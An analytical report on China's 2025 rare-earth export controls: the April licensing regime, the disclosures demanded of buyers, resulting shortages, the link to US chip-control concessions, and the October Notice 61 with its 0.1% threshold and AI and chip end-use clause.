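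The notice took effect on the day it appeared, so buyers had no chance to stock up, unlike before the gallium controls. It names no country and cites national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. A MOFCOM spokesperson repeated those reasons the same day, according to CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025). Few people outside China accepted this explanation. The European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, said in its *Statement on China's Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements* (2025) that the controls appeared to be a reaction to US tariffs, even though they affected every other country too.

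An ordinary licence requirement had a legal advantage, because the retaliation clause in Article 48 of the Export Control Law does not cover tariffs. It also gave MOFCOM more control than a ban, because the ministry could end the shortage for one buyer and prolong it for another without changing the rule or announcing anything. Every shipment of the listed goods had to stop until the ministry approved it. Under the 45-working-day limit, an application accepted on 7 April, the first working day after the notice, could lawfully have waited until about 11 June. For a factory with a few weeks' stock of magnets, a wait that long is as bad as a ban.

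### Applying for a licence

A week before the controls began, MOFCOM published a guide to dual-use licence applications, which CISTEC translated into Japanese. Suppose a German company orders motor magnets containing dysprosium from a Chinese factory. Under the guide, the application goes roughly as follows:

1. The factory prepares a technical description or test report showing how the magnets match the entry on the control list.
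2. The German company signs a certificate naming the end user and the end use. The use has to be specific, not just a general field such as "automotive". The company also supplies a profile of itself, including its assets, number of employees and main products.
3. The factory adds the sales contract, identity documents for its managers and a Chinese translation of the certificate. It files the application online and sends the signed original of the certificate to the provincial commerce office, which passes the case to MOFCOM.
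4. MOFCOM reviews the application, with other departments if necessary. If it sends the file back for more material, the 45 working days start only when the complete file arrives.
5. The factory presents the licence to customs. A licence normally lasts six months and covers one shipment, though a single application can produce up to 12 licences for successive shipments.

The factory applies for the licence, but it depends on its customer for much of the paperwork. Zhou (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that incomplete or inconsistent submissions are among the most frequent causes of delay. The guide's list of common mistakes includes stamped instead of handwritten signatures and contract dates that don't match. Some of the delay in 2025 was therefore probably ordinary bureaucracy, made worse by thousands of exporters and buyers learning the procedure at once.

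Magnet makers also had to submit a separate application for each "formula", according to Chinese industry insiders in a report carried by SMM, so a factory that sold magnets with several different dysprosium contents had to apply several times. The insiders said reviews usually took 45 to 60 working days. Tianhe Magnetic Material, one of the first companies to receive approval, was to deliver its first batch to Volkswagen.

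Customs officers could hold up even unlisted products at the port. The April notice tells them to hold goods while they resolve any doubt about the exporter's declaration. The Financial Times' *China's tighter export controls squeeze wider range of rare earths* reported that, after the June deal with Washington, officials began demanding extra inspections and outside chemical tests for products not on the original list. One person complained that a single sensitive word such as "magnet" was enough to trigger an inspection. On 16 June the customs authority published detailed rules for handling doubts about declarations, and CISTEC feared these rules would delay magnet exports further.

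### What buyers had to disclose

The guide requires the company profile, the end-use certificate and the technical description. Photographs of the buyer's products and production site are optional, as is information about past dealings. An exporter may have to justify the quantity, and can do so by describing the end user's production capacity and its customers' demand. The guide does not explicitly require the buyer to name those customers, but its list of documents ends with anything else that MOFCOM requires, so officials can lawfully ask for much more.

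Schandert (2025), in *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn*, collected buyers' accounts of the information they supplied to obtain licences. B&C Speakers, an Italian loudspeaker maker, sent photographs and a video of its production line, customer names, market information and some purchase orders with the buyers' names blurred. Its supply chain director said that officials would otherwise have set the papers aside and waited. Magnet Applications, a British company, had several applications rejected in April for lack of end-user verification. After it began sending photographs of magnets in production and information on the final customers, it won several approvals.

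These accounts come from companies with an interest in easier licensing, but they are specific, and the companies put their names to them. They also fit the guide, since the material it calls optional seems to have been what got applications approved. The evidence that China misused the information is much weaker. The head of Magnosphere, a German magnet company, described the process as China "obtaining information officially rather than trying to steal it", but none of the companies Schandert quotes reported a leak. Magnet Applications advised its customers to leave trade secrets out.

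A licensing office has good reasons to ask who will use a magnet that might end up in a missile, and American officials ask similar questions about chips. But the answers also show which factories have no other supplier. Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (2025) reported that German companies were giving Beijing supply-chain information that Berlin did not have. The European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) describes one attempt to gather such information in Europe, a platform on which European companies can register their Chinese licence requests and customs problems.

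In some ways these files reveal more than location verification would. B&C's file showed Chinese officials its production line and customers, as well as where its magnets were.

### Magnet exports and factory shortages

China's magnet exports to the United States fell to 46 tonnes in May 2025, then recovered to 619 tonnes in July, according to Bloomberg's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). Reuters' *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June* (2025) gives the June figure as 353 tonnes. S&P Global calculates that July's exports almost exactly matched the monthly average for 2024, so May's were about 93% below that average.

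Total exports also recovered. They reached 5,577 tonnes in July, nearly 75% more than in June and slightly more than in July 2024, according to Kitco (2025).

The licences explain only part of the fall in May. American tariffs on Chinese goods were extremely high until the middle of the month, which must have put off some buyers. The customs figures also include magnets without terbium or dysprosium. A drop of 93% suggests that many shipments of those magnets stopped too, either because of the tariffs or because exporters and customs officers were cautious.

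Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. In Europe, around 40 companies met MOFCOM officials on 27 May to explain their difficulties. Approvals then increased, and the European Chamber thought China had used information from European industry to put the most urgent cases first and avoid a major crisis. Disruption was still severe, and by 6 June the delays were affecting production lines in Europe and elsewhere.

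Companies were still reporting shortages in September, although the July figures had made the problem look nearly over. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had announced an improved mechanism for rare-earth exports after a summit in Beijing in July. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that many European companies, especially smaller ones, still faced significant disruption. Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) cited a European Chamber figure that China had approved only 19 of 141 applications. This is probably a poor guide to the overall approval rate. The Chamber's president, Jens Eskelund, had said that the Chamber had taken up more than 140 applications, and companies are more likely to ask for help with an application that is stuck.

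A Chamber survey published on 1 December 2025 covered Chinese export controls in general. Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning* reported that 40% of respondents said approval took longer than the official 45 days, and 40% said it had added more than two months to delivery times. Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China's Controls on Critical Goods* (2025) reported that one company estimated its extra costs could exceed €250 million, and another put its own at about 20% of its global revenue for 2025. A MOFCOM spokesman disputed the general picture, saying that China had consistently approved compliant applications for civilian use in a timely manner, according to Wang (2025) in China Daily. Both accounts could be true if MOFCOM does not count an application as compliant until it has received everything it asked for.

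Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks* reports that 32% of respondents to the December survey were looking for other sources and 36% planned to help develop supply outside China. Both efforts will be slow because few plants outside China can refine heavy rare earths.

### Geneva and London

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to remove most of the tariffs that each side had added since early April. China also promised to suspend or cancel its non-tariff countermeasures from the same period, but it kept the rare-earth licensing requirement. Washington evidently expected the agreement to restore supplies. However, the notice of 4 April named no country and was not labelled a countermeasure, so Beijing could treat it as an ordinary export control that the promise did not cover.

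Cui Fan, the Chinese trade law professor who advises MOFCOM, recounts what followed in an essay translated by Geopolitechs. On 13 May, the day after the Geneva statement, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. It later softened the wording, but China accused it of bullying. On 23 May the United States announced controls on exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and blocked three shipments to China. By the end of the month it had told three makers of chip design software to suspend services to Chinese customers and paused licences for sales to COMAC, China's state aircraft manufacturer. Cui cites foreign press reports that these measures were meant to punish China for being slow to resume rare-earth exports.

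Each government could now hold up something the other needed. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. This time the US delegation included the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the US export controls. China agreed to review and approve qualifying licence applications under its own laws, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. According to Cui, China did not promise to abolish the licences.

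Cui considers this important because Washington had always maintained that export controls were a matter of national security and so not negotiable. He writes that the London meeting was probably the first time in talks between the two countries that Washington had given some kind of response to Chinese concerns about the controls. That overlooks the ban on ZTE, which Trump lifted in 2018 after an appeal from Xi, though that ban was a penalty against one company. In London the United States offered to negotiate controls on whole categories of goods and software, and sent the official in charge of them to the talks.

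### General licences and the system in late 2026

A general licence lets an exporter ship specified goods repeatedly, to one or more named end users, for up to three years. Under the State Council's 2024 regulations, the exporter needs an internal compliance system, a record of exporting the goods, and fairly stable sales channels and customers. An exporter is ineligible if it has received a serious export control penalty in the past five years or is the wholly owned Chinese subsidiary of a company on the control list.

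The regulations already provided for general licences when the rare-earth controls began, but exporters first had to build a record under the new rules. On 18 December 2025 MOFCOM (2025) confirmed that it had approved some applications. The licence belongs to the Chinese exporter, so a foreign factory benefits only if its supplier qualifies and covers the factory under the licence. MOFCOM also keeps its leverage, because it can suspend a licence if it finds that the circumstances behind the approval have changed significantly, and revoke it if it decides that the change poses a serious risk to national security or interests.

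The April 2025 controls were still in force at the start of December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The truce suspended only China's wider controls of October 2025. China has offered European buyers a faster procedure called a "green channel", but in April 2026 Zhou found its effect on waiting times still unclear and advised companies to plan for the standard review.

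Pillsbury notes that MOFCOM exempts electronic components and products made by further processing the controlled magnets. An Italian loudspeaker maker that imports magnets therefore needs its supplier to get a licence, while a Chinese competitor can probably export finished loudspeakers without one. Intentionally or not, the exemption gives manufacturers a reason to move production to China or buy components there.

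The recovery in trade has not lasted everywhere. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) reports that China's exports of rare earths and related products in June 2026 were down 49% by volume from a year earlier to the United States and 44% to Japan, but more than doubled to the Netherlands. Licensing is only one possible cause. China's rare earth exports to all countries fell further in July, and analysts quoted in Mining Weekly's *China's July rare earth exports hit a four-month low amid demand lull* (2026) attributed that drop to weak summer demand after buyers had stocked up in the spring.

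On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM also put ten American companies on its control list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are both trying to build a supply chain outside China. Analysts quoted in S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026) expected the listing to widen the gap between Chinese and Western prices and increase the pressure to find other suppliers.

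### What Beijing learned about chip controls

The case that rare earths changed American chip policy rests mainly on two decisions. In the first, Washington lifted its restrictions on chip design software after the London talks. It had imposed them only weeks earlier, reportedly to make China release rare earths, so lifting them restored the access China had in early May.

The second decision was more valuable to China. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. In July Nvidia announced that the government would start granting licences for it, and Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets. His statement is strong evidence of a link, though it doesn't prove that magnets were the deciding factor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change and met Trump a few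 days before the announcement. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China, which suggests that the administration was willing to bargain over chip controls for reasons unrelated to rare earths.

Neither decision changed the main controls of October 2022, so China still could not buy Nvidia's best chips or the most advanced chipmaking machines. Cui saw no sign of progress on export controls when negotiators met in Stockholm at the end of July, although magnet exports had returned to normal by then. The London deal did not prevent new restrictions either. In September the United States added more than 30 Chinese companies to its Entity List, then extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones.

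Beijing therefore had good reason to conclude that a magnet shortage could get recent chip controls reversed, but little reason to think it could get the older ones removed. It may also have noticed that American concessions stopped once magnet exports resumed. Washington could similarly conclude that its own restrictions gave it leverage, since those on software, ethane and aircraft parts had helped bring China back to negotiations.

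Both governments had traded controls that they had described as matters of national security. China has since tried a similar exchange with Europe. According to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), MOFCOM said on 15 October 2026 that it was ready to keep making rare-earth licences easier for European buyers to get, and in return asked Europe to help resolve key cases involving dual-use licences for Chinese companies.

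## October 2025: rules on rare-earth goods made abroad and on advanced chip uses

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM published six notices on export controls. Four, issued jointly with the customs authority, add goods to the control system, and Notice 62 adds rare-earth technology. Notice 61, MOFCOM's first formal use of Article 49 of the 2024 dual-use regulations, applies to certain rare-earth goods that foreign companies make or trade outside China. It requires a separate review for materials that go into advanced chips or into AI research with potential military uses.

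MOFCOM suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025), before most of it had taken effect. There is therefore almost no record of how officials would have applied it, and most of the evidence comes from the text of the notice.

### Three classes of goods

Clause 1 requires foreign companies and individuals to get a MOFCOM licence before they export certain goods to any country other than China. An annex lists the goods in two parts. Part 1 has 13 raw materials: the seven rare-earth metals that MOFCOM began licensing in April 2025, four of their alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. Part 2 has samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, parts that contain any of these magnets, and thin-film targets. The licence requirement covers:

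- Part 2 goods made abroad, if Part 1 materials from China account for at least 0.1% of their value
- goods in either part made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets
- goods in either part that originally came from China

The rule on Chinese content is a de minimis rule, and the rule on Chinese technology is a foreign direct product rule. Both were due to start on 1 December 2025. The rule on Chinese goods, which covers resale, took effect immediately.

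English accounts of the technology rule differ on whether the technology must be Chinese. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), as translated by CSET, covers goods made abroad with rare-earth technology from any country if they "use rare earths originally produced in China". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the rule covers "products manufactured using Chinese technology".

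The Chinese text supports the law firm's reading. It covers goods produced abroad 使用原产于中国的稀土开采、冶炼分离、金属冶炼、磁材制造、稀土二次资源回收利用相关技术. Here 使用 means "using", 原产于中国的 means "originating in China", and 相关技术 means "related technology". The five processes listed between the last two phrases start with 稀土开采, "rare-earth mining". CSET's translation separates 稀土 ("rare earths") from "mining" and treats it as an ingredient. But the only object of "using" is the technology, so the technology has to be Chinese, while the rare earths can come from anywhere.

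CSET's reading would also mean that the 0.1% threshold had no effect for magnets. Every magnet factory uses magnet-making technology, so any listed magnet made abroad from Chinese rare earths would need a licence, however small the amount of those rare earths in it.

The difference matters most to companies trying to replace Chinese supply. Suppose a plant in Texas extracts dysprosium oxide from Australian ore using a Chinese separation process. Under the Chinese text, but not under CSET's translation, the plant would need MOFCOM's permission to sell the oxide to Japan, even though none of the material had ever been in China. The notice doesn't explain how to decide where a technology originated, which would be difficult because the industry has shared its methods across borders for decades.

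### The 0.1% threshold

Suppose a Japanese company makes a motor module containing a dysprosium magnet and sells it to a Dutch machine builder for $5,000. If the module contains $6 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths, they make up 0.12% of its value and the company needs a licence. If it contains $4 worth, the share is 0.08% and the content rule does not apply, although the technology rule still might. At the usual American threshold of 25%, the content rule would apply only if the controlled content were worth more than $1,250.

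The table compares the Chinese threshold with the American ones. BIS has no threshold for some goods, including certain encryption technology, certain powerful computers, many military items bound for countries under American arms embargoes, and some chipmaking equipment.

| Rule | When it applies | Controlled content that triggers it in a $5,000 product |
|---|---|---|
| China, 0.1% | Listed magnets, parts containing them and targets, going anywhere except China | $5 or more |
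| United States, 25% | Most products, to most countries | More than $1,250 |
| United States, 10% | Most products, to the most heavily sanctioned countries | More than $500 |
| United States, zero | Specified products, usually to specified countries or users | Any amount |

Comparing the 0.1% and 25% thresholds directly exaggerates how much stricter the Chinese rule is. Rare earths are a tiny part of the cost of most products that contain them, so a 25% threshold would cover little beyond the raw materials and some magnets. Controlled American parts are often expensive chips, which can easily make up a quarter of a machine's value. China needed a very low threshold if it wanted the rule to cover motors and other components.

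The zero threshold is the closest American equivalent, and Chinese officials often cite it. Cui Fan writes in an essay for Geopolitechs that in October 2022 the United States adopted a zero threshold for China that covered anything with a trace of controlled American technology. This description is too broad, because in BIS's current text the zero threshold covers only specified goods, and a 25% threshold still applies to ordinary foreign-made products bound for China.

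One American zero-threshold rule, which covers certain lithography machines for making advanced chips, also has an exception that Notice 61 lacks. The rule does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. An ally can therefore replace the American rule by adopting a similar one. Under Notice 61, a Japanese exporter would have needed MOFCOM's approval even if Japan had controlled the same magnets.

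The notice also does not explain how to calculate the percentage. BIS guidance tells exporters to use fair market values and not to reduce them through accounting conventions, but Notice 61 does not say whether a company should value its dysprosium at the Chinese price or at the price outside China, which can be much higher. If the Japanese company's $4 of material would cost $8 in Europe, the module could be above or below the threshold depending on which price is used. The threshold itself is also slightly uncertain, because Clause 1 covers goods at 0.1% "and above", while the notice's model declaration for buyers says "above 0.1%".

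### Would the rule have covered phones and cars?

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told reporters on 15 October that a company selling a Korean-made phone to Australia would first need China's approval, because the phone's chips might contain Chinese rare earths. He said the same of an American car sold to Mexico. Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay* includes a transcript of the remarks.

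Greer's reason was wrong, because chips are not on the list. A chip factory may use a listed target to coat a wafer, but Part 2 covers the target, not the resulting chip. The entry for "parts, components and modules" covers only those that contain listed magnets. Geopolitechs' *Expert Suggests China Could Differentiate the U.S. From Other Countries* reports MOFCOM's reply that the rule was limited to magnets, related components, targets and similar goods already on China's control list.

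But phones and cars also contain magnets, and the notice is less clear about them than MOFCOM suggested. A finished car is not a part or a component. Under the model declaration, however, any independently usable product that buyers make from the goods is controlled if its Chinese rare-earth content exceeds 0.1% of its value, which could include a whole car.

Most cars would probably have fallen below the 0.1% threshold. The IEA estimates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, which implies that rare earths make up about 0.05% of that cost. This presumably includes neodymium, which is not on the list. Car motors are much more likely to exceed the threshold. The burden would therefore have fallen mainly on companies that ship components across borders, which would still have disrupted carmakers.

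Some of those companies would have faced a stricter rule than their Chinese competitors. The April controls exempt processed products, so a factory in China can probably export a finished motor without a licence. Under Notice 61, a factory in Japan would have needed a licence to export a similar motor to Germany, though not to China.

### Military users and the 50% ownership rules

Under Clause 2, officials are to refuse, in principle, applications to supply foreign military users, companies on MOFCOM's control list or watch list, or subsidiaries and branches in which a listed company holds at least 50%. Under Clause 3, they are also to refuse, in principle, applications for goods that might be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes, or to improve "military potential", a term the notice does not define.

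The United States had introduced its own 50% ownership rule ten days earlier. Until then, when a company was on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist, the restrictions covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new firms, which BIS then had to find and list one by one. From 29 September 2025, the same restrictions automatically applied to any entity at least half-owned by listed entities.

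The rule requires exporters to find out who owns each customer, and BIS can penalise them for a violation even if they did not know about the ownership. If they cannot determine the ownership, they have to resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence. A large minority stake held by a listed company is also a warning sign that calls for further checks. BIS based the rule on one that the US Treasury has long used for financial sanctions, and argued that exporters should already be familiar with the Treasury rule.

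The American rule is stricter about shared ownership. If one listed company owns 30% of a joint venture and another owns 25%, BIS adds the stakes together and the restrictions apply. Clause 2 refers to a listed company's own subsidiaries and has no provision for adding stakes together, so it probably would not cover the same joint venture.

The Chinese rule is stricter than the American one about companies that officials could not check. BIS decided not to apply its 50% rule to the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose use of American goods it could not confirm. Notice 61 applies its 50% rule to MOFCOM's similar watch list. It is also stricter than the 2024 regulations, which let a Chinese exporter seek a separate licence for each sale to a company on the watch list. But no names from that list had been published yet, so the clause had no visible effect in October 2025.

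### The chip and AI clause

Clause 4 requires case-by-case review when the end use is:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for those chips
- AI research and development with potential military uses

This end-use control covers magnets, targets and the other listed goods, but not the chips themselves or AI software. A Japanese company would have applied in the ordinary way to ship its motor to a washing-machine factory, but an application to ship the same motor to a maker of advanced lithography machines would have come under clause 4.

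Case-by-case review is milder than the refusal in principle that applies to military users. MOFCOM promised to grant compliant applications for civilian uses, and clause 4 doesn't withdraw that promise. The clause is mainly a warning that officials will examine each application individually, and it doesn't list what would count in an applicant's favour. The AI category also overlaps with clause 3. An official could refuse an application for a magnet for an AI laboratory's equipment because the magnet might improve military potential, or review it case by case because the magnet would contribute to AI with potential military uses. The notice has no criteria for deciding which clause applies.

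Geopolitechs calls the technical limits in clause 4 almost identical to those in American chip controls, which is true for logic chips. BIS restricts equipment for "advanced-node integrated circuits", which include logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below and are the subject of its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Chinese and American limits both cover every leading AI chip.

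The memory limits differ more. For flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, the American definition starts at 128 layers and China's starts at 256. The American definition also covers advanced DRAM, the working memory that AI chips depend on. China's memory limit doesn't seem to cover DRAM, because manufacturers do not classify it by hundreds of layers. China may have chosen the higher number to focus on the newest flash memory from companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix.

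The American controls also extend further down the supply chain, covering finished AI chips as well as the tools for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for the contract factories that make and package chips. China has no comparable position in finished AI chips, so it uses clause 4 to apply its leverage earlier in the chain, to materials and components.

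Ten days earlier, MOFCOM had condemned the American 50% rule for stretching the idea of national security. Its own clause is based on the argument that a civilian technology should be restricted because it might have a military use. Chinese officials have criticised the same argument in American policy.

### Chipmakers' exposure

Chipmaking uses rare earths mostly in its machines. According to Geopolitechs, dysprosium keeps the magnets in lithography machines and ion implanters (which shoot charged atoms into silicon) strong at high temperatures. Some other chipmaking equipment uses samarium-cobalt magnets. Yttrium oxide and yttrium fluoride line the chambers of plasma etching machines and protect them from corrosion.

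The annex to Notice 61 lists yttrium metal and yttrium targets, but not yttrium oxide or yttrium fluoride. A foreign-made etching chamber lined with Chinese yttrium oxide would therefore not have needed a licence under the content rule. The April controls still require a licence to export the oxide itself from China.

ASML was the most obvious company at risk. A person familiar with the company told Geopolitechs that it was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. The 0.1% threshold would have given its complete machines some protection, since a $200 million machine would need to contain $200,000 of controlled Chinese rare earths to reach it. But a lithography machine contains thousands of parts from suppliers in several countries, and a single motor shipped to the Netherlands could exceed the threshold. So could a spare part shipped from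 ASML to a factory in Taiwan. Other equipment makers, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, would have had to check their parts too.

TSMC's exposure was less direct. Asia Times argues that the new rules could affect the Taiwanese company's chip sales to American firms by requiring Chinese licences for essential materials. TSMC would not have needed a licence to ship a chip, but it could have lost output if MOFCOM delayed supplies of targets or replacement parts for its machines. An analyst on ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology policy, doubted that China had much leverage over such companies, and called a threat to shut TSMC out of the Chinese market "very empty". That threat does seem empty, because China needs the chips. But how long TSMC could run its machines without new parts would depend on the stocks that it and its suppliers held.

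### Applications and the declaration passed down the chain

Clause 5 exempts humanitarian exports, such as equipment for emergency medicine or disaster relief. The exporter must email MOFCOM within ten working days of shipment and promise that the goods will not harm China's security or interests.

Under clause 6, the foreign company applies to MOFCOM itself or hires an agent in China to do so. This differs from the April licences, for which the Chinese supplier applies. The Chinese version of the documents is authoritative. A company unsure whether its product is covered can ask by email.

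Clause 7 creates a paper trail. When a Chinese company exports a Part 1 material, it must tell customs the final destination and give the buyer a "declaration of compliance". (CSET's translation has Part 2 here, but the Chinese text and the notice's own instructions both have Part 1.) The buyer passes a declaration to its own customer, and so on. In the example of the Japanese motor, the process might go like this:

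1. A Chinese company sells dysprosium metal to a magnet maker in Japan. It obtains an export licence and fills in the controlled share on the declaration as 100%.
2. The magnet maker sells magnets to the motor company, also in Japan. It needs no licence from MOFCOM for a sale within Japan, but it has to pass on a declaration with a new percentage.
3. The motor company works out that its $5,000 module contains 0.12% controlled material. It applies to MOFCOM before shipping the module to the Netherlands and sends the Dutch buyer a declaration.
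4. The Dutch company builds the module into a $100,000 machine. If the machine has no other controlled content, the share falls to 0.006% and the content rule no longer applies.

CSET's translation places the domestic sales mentioned in the instructions "within China". The Chinese phrase, 国内转移, means a transfer within a country but doesn't specify which one. Since it describes what a foreign exporter does outside China, it more likely refers to the exporter's own country, as in step 2.

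A company that receives materials without a declaration can ask its supplier for one. A declaration does not excuse anyone from making their own checks. The declarations would have tracked Chinese rare earths from factory to factory, much as location verification is meant to track chips. However, each declaration goes to the next buyer, so MOFCOM would see the information only when someone applied for a licence or officials investigated.

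The notice has no penalties of its own. Chinese customs officers cannot stop a shipment from Osaka to Rotterdam, so MOFCOM's main sanction would have been to put a company that broke the rules on its control list and cut off its future supplies from China. That would have done little harm to a company that no longer needed Chinese materials.

### Technology, equipment and the other goods

Notice 62 complements the technology rule in Notice 61. It requires a licence to export technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths, for making magnets, or for assembling, repairing or upgrading the production lines. According to a Japanese translation of the notice, a catch-all clause also requires exporters to apply for a licence before supplying any unlisted product, technology or service that they know the recipient will use for these activities abroad.

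China already restricted much of this technology under a separate catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Cui writes in Geopolitechs that the catalogue treated technology as exported only when it crossed the border, whereas Notice 62 also covers giving it to a foreigner inside China. Licensing a patent, doing joint research and hiring a consultant can all count as exports. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese citizens need permission to give substantial help to rare-earth projects abroad, and compares this to the American rule barring US citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China. A retired Chinese engineer who advised a refinery in Malaysia without permission could therefore break the law even if he took no documents there.

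MOFCOM said it had found foreigners illegally acquiring Chinese technology and supplying rare-earth goods to military users. Cheng Hui, a researcher at an academy under the ministry, also gave an economic reason. In an interview quoted by Geopolitechs, Cheng said that China's lead in refining and magnet making was the key to its place at the top of the global value chain, and that stronger controls were necessary to secure these industries. This resembles Xi's 2020 instruction to extend China's lead where it was already strong. China's leverage over goods weakens as buyers build their own refineries, and restrictions on technology slow that process.

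The four joint notices were due to take effect on 8 November 2025:

- Notice 55 covers superhard materials, including synthetic diamond powder, diamond wire saws and equipment for making diamond.
- Notice 56 covers rare-earth processing equipment, down to the stirring paddles and motors of certain tanks, as well as ores and chemicals.
- Notice 57 adds holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven rare earths controlled since April.
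- Notice 58 covers high-performance lithium batteries, battery materials, artificial graphite for anodes and the equipment for making them.

These are ordinary controls on exports from China. Notice 61 does not extend to batteries, diamonds or the five additional rare earths, although MOFCOM could later use Article 49 to control foreign-made products that contain them.

### Reply or escalation?

Cui describes the October rules as a restrained reply to the American 50% rule. He points out that China's control list named only 82 entities, while the American Entity List named more than 1,100 in mainland China, and that the 50% rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to many thousands of companies. China's extraterritorial rules covered only certain rare-earth goods. They also treated every country alike, whereas American rules sort countries into groups and single China out.

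American officials saw the rules as a much larger move. Greer called them a "global supply chain power grab" and "not proportional retaliation". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the dispute as "China versus the world". Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that an equivalent American rule would require a licence for every sale anywhere in the world of any chip made with American technology. The translation of Cui's essay attributes this argument to "David Sacks", but it gives him Doshi's job title, and a few lines later Cui answers "Rush Doshi's logic".

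The timing supports Cui. MOFCOM condemned the American rule about an hour after its announcement and promised to take "necessary measures". Ten days later, MOFCOM issued Notice 61, which also contained a 50% rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a MOFCOM spokesman presented the measures as a response to both the American rule and the risk of diversion. The Chinese law firm Han Kun also considers them both a targeted reply to recent American restrictions and a further step in building China's export control system.

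MOFCOM's formal explanation did not mention the American rule. In the statement carried by SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), a spokesperson said that foreign companies had passed controlled Chinese rare earths to military users, but gave no examples. Such diversion, if it was the problem, gave MOFCOM reason to act regardless of what the United States did. It is hard to see why a Korean motor company selling to Germany should have needed a licence if the notice was mainly a response to the United States.

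The American claim that China had prepared the rules in advance is almost certainly right, and Cui accepts it. China had already tried something similar informally. Geopolitechs cites South Korean reports that after the April controls, Chinese officials wrote to Korean manufacturers telling them not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors. Only the 50% rule looks like a late addition, because it is a short parenthesis in clause 2 that an official could have added quickly.

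But China's preparation does not show that the American rule was only an excuse, because governments often prepare retaliation and wait for an occasion to use it. The United States had also prepared its rule in advance. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS's New 50 Percent Rule* calls it "long-awaited", and BIS's advance copy has the docket number 250509-0083. BIS docket numbers seem to begin with a date, usually a week or two before publication, so this one suggests officials had registered a version by 9 May 2025, the day before the Geneva talks began. Both governments probably had their rules largely ready during the negotiations.

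The two sides also disagreed about whether the American rule had broken a truce. Chinese commentators believed that Washington had agreed not to introduce new technology restrictions during the talks, and Geopolitechs says Bessent reportedly promised this after the Madrid round in mid-September. Greer called this a "non-existent agreement" and said that the only published deal was the Geneva one, which covered tariffs and rare earths, and that the United States had kept to it. Outsiders cannot settle the point without a text of the supposed agreement. But American officials imposed new restrictions within two weeks of the Madrid talks, so they had little reason to be astonished by a response.

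Cui's claim of restraint is weaker. Most of Notice 61's effect did not depend on a blacklist, so comparing the two blacklists understates its reach. A company with no connection to the United States or any listed firm would still have needed a licence. The American 50% rule also burdened exporters everywhere, but only when they dealt with companies tied to a listed owner. China responded with a similar rule and a licensing system for a whole class of foreign-made goods. Cui holds that reciprocal measures need not be equal in scale, which supports calling the notice reciprocal but undercuts the claim that it was restrained.

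Doshi's comparison is fairly accurate. The United States does not require a licence for every chip made with its technology, and most ordinary chips can be sold in most countries without one. It came closer to such a rule for advanced AI chips in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that divided the world into three groups for access to them. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May. China's rule was narrower than the American rule Doshi imagined, because rare-earth magnets and targets are a much smaller class of goods than chips, but it was close to universal within that class.

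China applied the controls to all countries alike to show that it was not discriminating, but this gave Washington a way to recruit allies. After meetings in mid-October, the G7 countries agreed to coordinate their response to the controls. A Chinese trade expert quoted in Geopolitechs suggested that Beijing could instead rate countries by risk under Article 8 of the Export Control Law, offering exemptions to some and refusing them to others. The United States would probably have been in the strictest group. Such a rule would have been openly discriminatory, but it would have looked more like a countermeasure against the country that had provoked it.

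Greer also doubted that MOFCOM could run the system. He said it had lacked the staff to handle thousands of magnet applications earlier in the year, and that the new rule would multiply the work "by a thousand". The number was rhetorical, and Greer wanted the rule withdrawn, but European buyers' experience since April supports his basic point. With too few officials to review every shipment of motors between foreign countries, MOFCOM would have had to choose which companies to pursue.

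## The trade truce and the suspended controls

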